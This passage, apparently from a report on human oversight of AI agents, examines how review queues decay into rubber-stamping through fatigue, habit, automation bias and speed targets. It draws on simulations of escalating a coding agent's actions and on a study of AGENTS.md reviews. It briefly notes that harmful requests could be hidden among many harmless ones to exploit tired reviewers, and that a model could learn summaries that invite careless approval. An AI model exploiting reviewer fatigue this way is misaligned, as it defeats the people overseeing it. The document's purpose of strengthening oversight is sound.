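If reviewers have time for only 60 of 200 conflicts, the interim outcome stands for the other 140. Those cases are decided automatically in favor of the text or the check, which escalation was supposed to prevent, and some of the outcomes will be wrong. Pingen reports that platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the moderation decisions that users contested. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. People mostly contest decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate among unreviewed cases is probably lower, but it's unlikely to be negligible.

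Reviewing every action may not be the safest policy, because tired reviewers miss more. In Turan's simulation of reviewers who tire, the safest policy escalated only 64–72% of actions.

The objection is much weaker when reviewers rule on faulty pairs. A pair that waits today gets its ruling later in the week, and the airline can then correct the outcomes that are still reversible. This works as long as reviewers can handle faults faster than new ones appear. At 40 minutes each, one reviewer handles nine pairs a day. If three new pairs appear daily, the reviewer clears the initial 15 in less than three days. If twelve appear daily, the backlog grows by three a day, and the lowest-ranked pairs may never get a ruling. To prevent that, the airline could move a pair up the list the longer it waits.

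For cases that nobody will review, a person should at least decide whether the text or the check wins for each pair, after considering whom a mistake would harm. For example, when a platform doesn't supply the content in an eligible case, Appeals Centre Europe decides in the user's favour without examining the dispute. This places the burden of missing information on the party that could have provided it. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many of these default decisions. The airline could similarly give customers the benefit of the doubt on small charges, since it wrote both the policy and the check.

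Customers should also be able to ask for a person to review their case. If reviewers keep finding serious errors in the random sample and the airline can't hire more reviewers, it should limit the agent to fewer kinds of booking changes until the number of conflicts falls.

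## When volume turns review into automatic approval

Hiring enough reviewers to clear the queue doesn't guarantee that anyone examines the cases. Reviewers who rubber-stamp conflicts, approving them without examination, will usually uphold whatever the check decided. In the first row of the earlier cost table, where the check is wrong in 60% of conflicts, a careful reviewer brings the expected cost to 15. A reviewer who always upholds the check brings it to 65, which is worse than having no review, because the organisation pays for the review and still bears the full loss of 60 from following the check.

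Most reviewers will examine some cases and wave others through. If they rubber-stamp a share s of them, the expected cost in this example is

15 + 50s.

Once s passes one half, the organisation would lose less by automatically following the rule's text, where the loss is 40. A rubber-stamped ruling also looks the same on record as a careful one, so it can become a precedent.

Fatigue, habit, deference to the machine's verdict, and targets that reward speed can all lead reviewers to approve verdicts automatically. Each produces a long run of upheld verdicts, but they need different remedies.

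### Fatigue

Some of the clearest figures on fatigue come from medicine. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* cites a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings, so their failure rate on this measure rose by about half, from 22% to 34%.

The paper's own system, FALCON, divides images between a classifier and one person, and takes into account how many the person has already handled. It assumes that people's accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. After the peak, accuracy is

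w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − m)]),

where ρ is the number of cases the person has handled, m is the point at which half of the decline has happened, and k sets how steep the decline is. In a session of 100 cases, one of the paper's example curves gives an accuracy of 96% after 20 cases, 85% after about 38 and 73% after 60.

The shape of the curve comes from psychology research, but the researchers chose its numbers without fitting them to reviewers' performance. They set the lowest accuracy at 60–70% for medical images and 30–40% for photographs sorted by emotion. The main experiments also use simulated people. Only the mammogram study makes a comparison with real performance, and an airline can't use it to predict how quickly its reviewers will tire of baggage disputes.

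In these simulations, taking workload into account helped more when people tired noticeably than when they hardly tired. FALCON's accuracy on a set of everyday photographs, averaged over all the ways of splitting the work, was 76.2% with normal fatigue, compared with 71.6% for the best alternative. With rapid fatigue the figures were 71.7% and 67.5%, and when people hardly tired they were 79.7% and 77.3%. The simulations assume that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers before the next session, so they can't show whether breaks help.

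### How fatigue changes the best number of escalations

Turan uses a simpler curve to ask how many of a coding agent's actions a guard program should send to a person. If l is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C)).

Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum, r_min, at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions, catches 60% of dangerous ones by the 45th, and catches only 20% from the 65th onwards. The guard allows whatever it doesn't escalate. These are the results for the same 125 actions that Turan used to test risk scores:

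| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse because harmless actions use up attention that the dangerous ones need. But the safest share to escalate is still far above the reviewer's capacity (80 actions for a capacity of 25), because even an exhausted reviewer stops one in five of the dangerous actions that the guard would otherwise allow.

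Turan says that reviewer fatigue is an assumption, so the simulation shows only what would follow if it were true. Turan's labels for the actions are also open to dispute. When a language model rated the same actions in three personas, agreement between the personas had a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh, so actual losses could be higher.

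The simulation also gives all the work to one person in one session. Under the same assumptions, five fresh reviewers who took 25 actions each would catch every dangerous action. The result therefore supports shorter sessions as much as it supports fewer escalations.

Someone who wants a harmful action approved could exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding the request among many harmless ones. Reviewers can also be overwhelmed without an attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as a failure mode.

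### Habit

A well-rested reviewer may still stop reading if nearly every case ends the same way. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on why people struggle to supervise AI agents. They argue that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and don't easily switch to careful reasoning partway through. They describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent keeps asking for permission to continue and users stop paying attention to what they approve.

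These permission prompts are a familiar example of rubber-stamping, but they differ from conflicts over rules. A user who sees a prompt decides whether one action should go ahead, and usually wants the task finished. Most of what a competent agent proposes is acceptable, so a high approval rate doesn't show that users have stopped reading. A reviewer of a conflict sees two incompatible verdicts and has to explain which should stand. A long run of rulings for the same side is more suspicious than a high approval rate on prompts, though it could also mean that side is more reliable.

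A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide a habit of automatic approval. Suppose the check is right in 98 of 100 conflicts. A reviewer who always upholds it is 98% accurate but misses both of its errors. A colleague who reads every file and misjudges 5% of them is only 95% accurate but will probably catch both. The airline should therefore count reviewers' errors separately for cases where the check was wrong and cases where it was right.

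When reviewers nearly always rule the same way on disagreements between a clause and its check, those disagreements may not need routine escalation. Under the earlier cost formula, a review is hard to justify when one side is almost certainly correct, unless the stakes are very high. The airline could apply that side's result by default and have people review a random sample, instead of asking them to stay alert for hundreds of predictable cases.

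### Deference to the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent scrutiny. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and compares what they expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. In one study of live facial recognition in London, police officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were. The officers were supposed to check the matches and did not have to act on them.

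Training may not solve this. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system. Explanations haven't reliably helped either. In some experiments, they made people trust an algorithm's recommendation more even when it was wrong.

People don't always defer, however. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Green concludes more broadly that people are bad at deciding when to overrule an algorithm, but also mentions some evidence to the contrary. Staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

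Most of this research concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A conflict between a rule's text and its check gives the reviewer some protection against automatic approval, because the file contains two verdicts rather than a single recommendation. That protection disappears if the screen presents the check's verdict as the system's decision, with a button to approve it. A model's explanation of the conflict could have the same effect. The short reasons models give for their flags save time, but reviewers should see them only after forming their own view.

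### Targets that reward speed

A target for the number of cases can make rubber-stamping the rational choice. Suppose the airline expects each reviewer to decide 60 cases in six hours. Upholding the check takes three minutes, but overruling it takes twelve, because the reviewer has to write a reason and request an amendment. If x is the number of times the reviewer overrules the check, the work fits into the day only if

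3(60 − x) + 12x ≤ 360,

so x can be at most 20. If the check is wrong in 36 of the 60 cases, at least 16 wrong verdicts will stand even if the reviewer is rested and conscientious.

The times are invented, but overruling probably takes longer in most organisations. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding good oversight and removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, though they don't test this. An organisation can at least avoid the problem in the example by planning for the time a correct ruling takes, with separate allowances for simple and difficult cases.

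### How people review changes to agents' instructions

The closest field evidence concerns changes to rules rather than rulings on conflicts. Many software projects contain files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which hold plain-language instructions for coding agents about which commands to run and which files to leave alone. No compiler or test can check whether such an instruction is true or necessary, so review is the main safeguard. Developers usually propose a change in a pull request, where others can comment before it is accepted.

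Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed these files in 2,246 projects. (They are a different team from the one that wrote case B.) They read the comments to see whether anyone had raised a concern about the instructions themselves:

| Review of the instruction file | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effective review of the pull request | 721 | 25.1% |
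| Comments only on other matters | 949 | 33.1% |
| Comments on the file, but no real concern | 408 | 14.2% |
| At least one real concern | 792 | 27.6% |

The researchers report that 71.9% of the changes received no substantive review, although their own counts give 72.4%. In most of these cases, nobody commented on the instructions. Rubber-stamping was a smaller problem. Approvals without evaluation, such as "looks good to me", made up 18.9% of human comments on the files. Earlier research on ordinary pull requests found a similar rate of 18%, though it used a different unit.

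One likely reason for the missing reviews is that 69% of the pull requests also changed other files, typically four. Reviewers often discussed the code and ignored the instructions. An organisation can reduce this problem by requiring a separate proposal for each rule change.

The sample covers only GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, from February 2021 to April 2026, and only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author. Yang and colleagues consider 71.9% a lower bound, since less popular projects get less review. But a developer may read a file carefully, find nothing wrong, and leave no comment. The census also doesn't measure reviewers' workload, so it can't show that volume caused the missing reviews.

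### Whether AI reviewers can fill the gap

Yang and colleagues also tested whether AI reviewers could raise the concerns that people had raised. They gave three coding agents the full project and 446 of the pull requests, for which they had confirmed 1,912 human concerns. An agent got credit only if it raised the same concern in the same direction:

| Agent | Model | Human concerns raised |
|---|---|---|
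| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.9% |

Together, the three agents raised 6.9% of the concerns. They were especially poor at questioning whether an instruction should exist. People had criticised 146 instructions as trivial or of little value, and the agents raised only one of those concerns. In one case, a person pointed out that a file referred to a directory that didn't exist, while OpenCode praised the same file for its folder structure.

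The low scores are partly due to how the agents were tested. A second person would also miss many of the first person's concerns, and the agents got no credit for finding other real problems. Each agent ran only once, and newer models may do better. Still, many of the missed concerns mattered. Developers had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed and that had a known outcome. This percentage is somewhat inflated because the researchers used developers' responses to help decide which concerns were valid.

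In the τ-bench audit, by contrast, models agreed with the researchers about as often as a second human team did. Those models answered a narrower question, whether a particular task was faulty. When people are short of time, a model is therefore likely to be more useful for investigating a specific conflict than for approving a whole amendment.

### Why naming an approver isn't enough

Organisations often try to prevent careless approval by recording who gave it. A named person has a reason to be careful, but being named doesn't ensure they have time, knowledge or the power to refuse. Green found seven policies that asked for "meaningful" human involvement, and none defined the term. They generally expected reviewers to be able to overrule the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to consider all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm. The power to overrule is easy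 to grant, but research suggests it doesn't improve decisions by itself. The other two are much harder to achieve.

Green also argues that oversight policies can shift blame. Senior officials choose the algorithm and decide how people will work with it, but the front-line employee who approved a decision takes the blame if it turns out badly. In the airline's case, a manager sets the number of reviewers and the target of 60 cases a day. If a tired reviewer upholds a wrong charge, the record contains the reviewer's name but nothing about the workload.

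The airline should therefore name someone responsible for the review process as well as for each ruling. Each record could also include the time spent on the case and how many cases the reviewer had already decided that day. An auditor could then tell whether a wrong ruling was an isolated mistake or the result of an unmanageable queue.

Green would go further and require government agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, with public review of the evidence. The airline could similarly test its reviewers on conflicts with known answers before the agent starts serving customers.

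### Detecting rubber-stamping

The most direct test is to plant conflicts with known answers among the real ones. Reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise them, and the rulings mustn't affect real customers. Retired precedents are a good source if the reviewer hasn't seen them before. As with the random sample of unreviewed cases, if the reviewer makes no errors on 60 planted conflicts, we can be 95% confident that their error rate on similar conflicts is below about 5%. At three conflicts a day, the test takes 20 working days, at about 18 minutes a day.

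A reviewer who always upholds the check is much quicker to detect, because they will fail every planted conflict in which the check is wrong. Someone with the 18% error rate estimated earlier would fail five out of five such conflicts only about once in 5,000 attempts. The planted cases should also include some in which the check is right, or a reviewer could pass by always overruling it.

Planted conflicts need agreed answers, so they reveal little about how well a reviewer handles vague rules. A blind second review can help with vague rules. A colleague rules on the same case without seeing the first ruling, and the airline compares the two. In the opening example, two careful reviewers who each err 10% of the time would disagree on 18% of cases. If one of them always upheld the check, they would disagree on 58%. But if both did, they would agree every time, so a high rate of agreement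 doesn't prove that either is reading the files.

Tracking the reversal rate, meaning how often reviewers overrule the check, requires no extra reviews. A steady fall is a warning if the mix of cases hasn't changed, but the rate could also fall because a round of amendments has reduced the number of faulty checks, which would be good news. Some guidance in Green's survey treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is effectively automated. A minimum reversal rate would still be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by overruling sound verdicts.

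Time per case is also easy to record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the cases become more complex. The airline should compare similar cases, since a dispute over three or four bags can be settled much faster than one over what counts as consent. Such records are a form of workplace surveillance, and if managers use them to rank reviewers, reviewers will learn to leave files open longer without reading them.

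These measures can help to identify the cause as well:

| Cause | What the airline would probably observe | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Errors increase during a session and fall after rest | Shorten sessions |
| Habit | Reviewers miss the rare outcome even early in the day | Stop routine escalation of predictable cases |
| Deference | Rulings change when the check's verdict is hidden | Ask for the reviewer's own answer first |
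| Speed targets | Errors fall when managers relax the target | Plan for the time that correct rulings take |

The airline can measure fatigue by comparing reviewers' accuracy on planted conflicts early and late in sessions. To detect a fall as large as the one in the mammogram study, it would need roughly 215 planted conflicts in each period. With four reviewers and three planted conflicts each per day, that would take about seven weeks. The airline should also randomise the order of cases, because reviewers who do the easy ones first will seem to get worse during the day.

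### Preventing it

A load cap limits how many cases one person decides in a session. Suppose Turan's curve applied to rulings, with a capacity of 25. If four reviewers shared the airline's 200 daily conflicts, each would decide 50 and get 87% of them right, leaving 26 wrong rulings a day. With eight reviewers and a cap of 25, none would be wrong. Four reviewers working two sessions with a long break between them might give the airline the same benefit, but only if the break restored their attention. Neither simulation tests whether it would.

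Ruling on faulty pairs instead of individual cases would also reduce the load. A reviewer decides about nine pairs a day, far fewer than 25. Each pair requires more concentration, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but the work is less repetitive and gives reviewers more reason to read.

To reduce deference, the airline could have reviewers give their own answer before they see the machine's. In case A, the reviewer would read the booking and the policy, write down that the customer owes nothing for the fourth bag, and only then see the checklist's limit of three. This adds little work, but Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

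Rotating reviewers between clauses gives them a change of task and brings a fresh reader to clauses that a colleague may have stopped questioning. If they rotate too often, nobody learns a clause well enough to notice an unusual case. Reviewers should also spend some time applying the policy without help from the check or a model, so that they stay able to recognise mistakes.

The evidence for all these measures is thin:

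| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training and instructions to verify | Tested on people; automation bias persisted |
| Explanations of the machine's verdict | Tested on people; little benefit, and sometimes more trust in wrong advice |
| Fewer escalations or limits on workload | Simulations by Turan and in the FALCON paper |
| Planted errors, time and reversal tracking, rotation, breaks | Mitchell and colleagues recommend them, drawing on other research, but do not test them |
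| Blind second review | No apparent trial on conflicts between an AI rule and its check |

Planted conflicts are probably the best place to start, because they test whether reviewers catch errors and can show whether any of the other measures works.

If a reviewer fails these tests, someone should re-examine the rulings made since the last successful test, in addition to giving the reviewer more training. They should start with the rulings that affect the most customers and suspend all of them as precedents until the re-examination is finished. Developers should also keep these rulings out of training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model trained on careless approvals could learn to write confident, simplified summaries that make more careless approvals likely.
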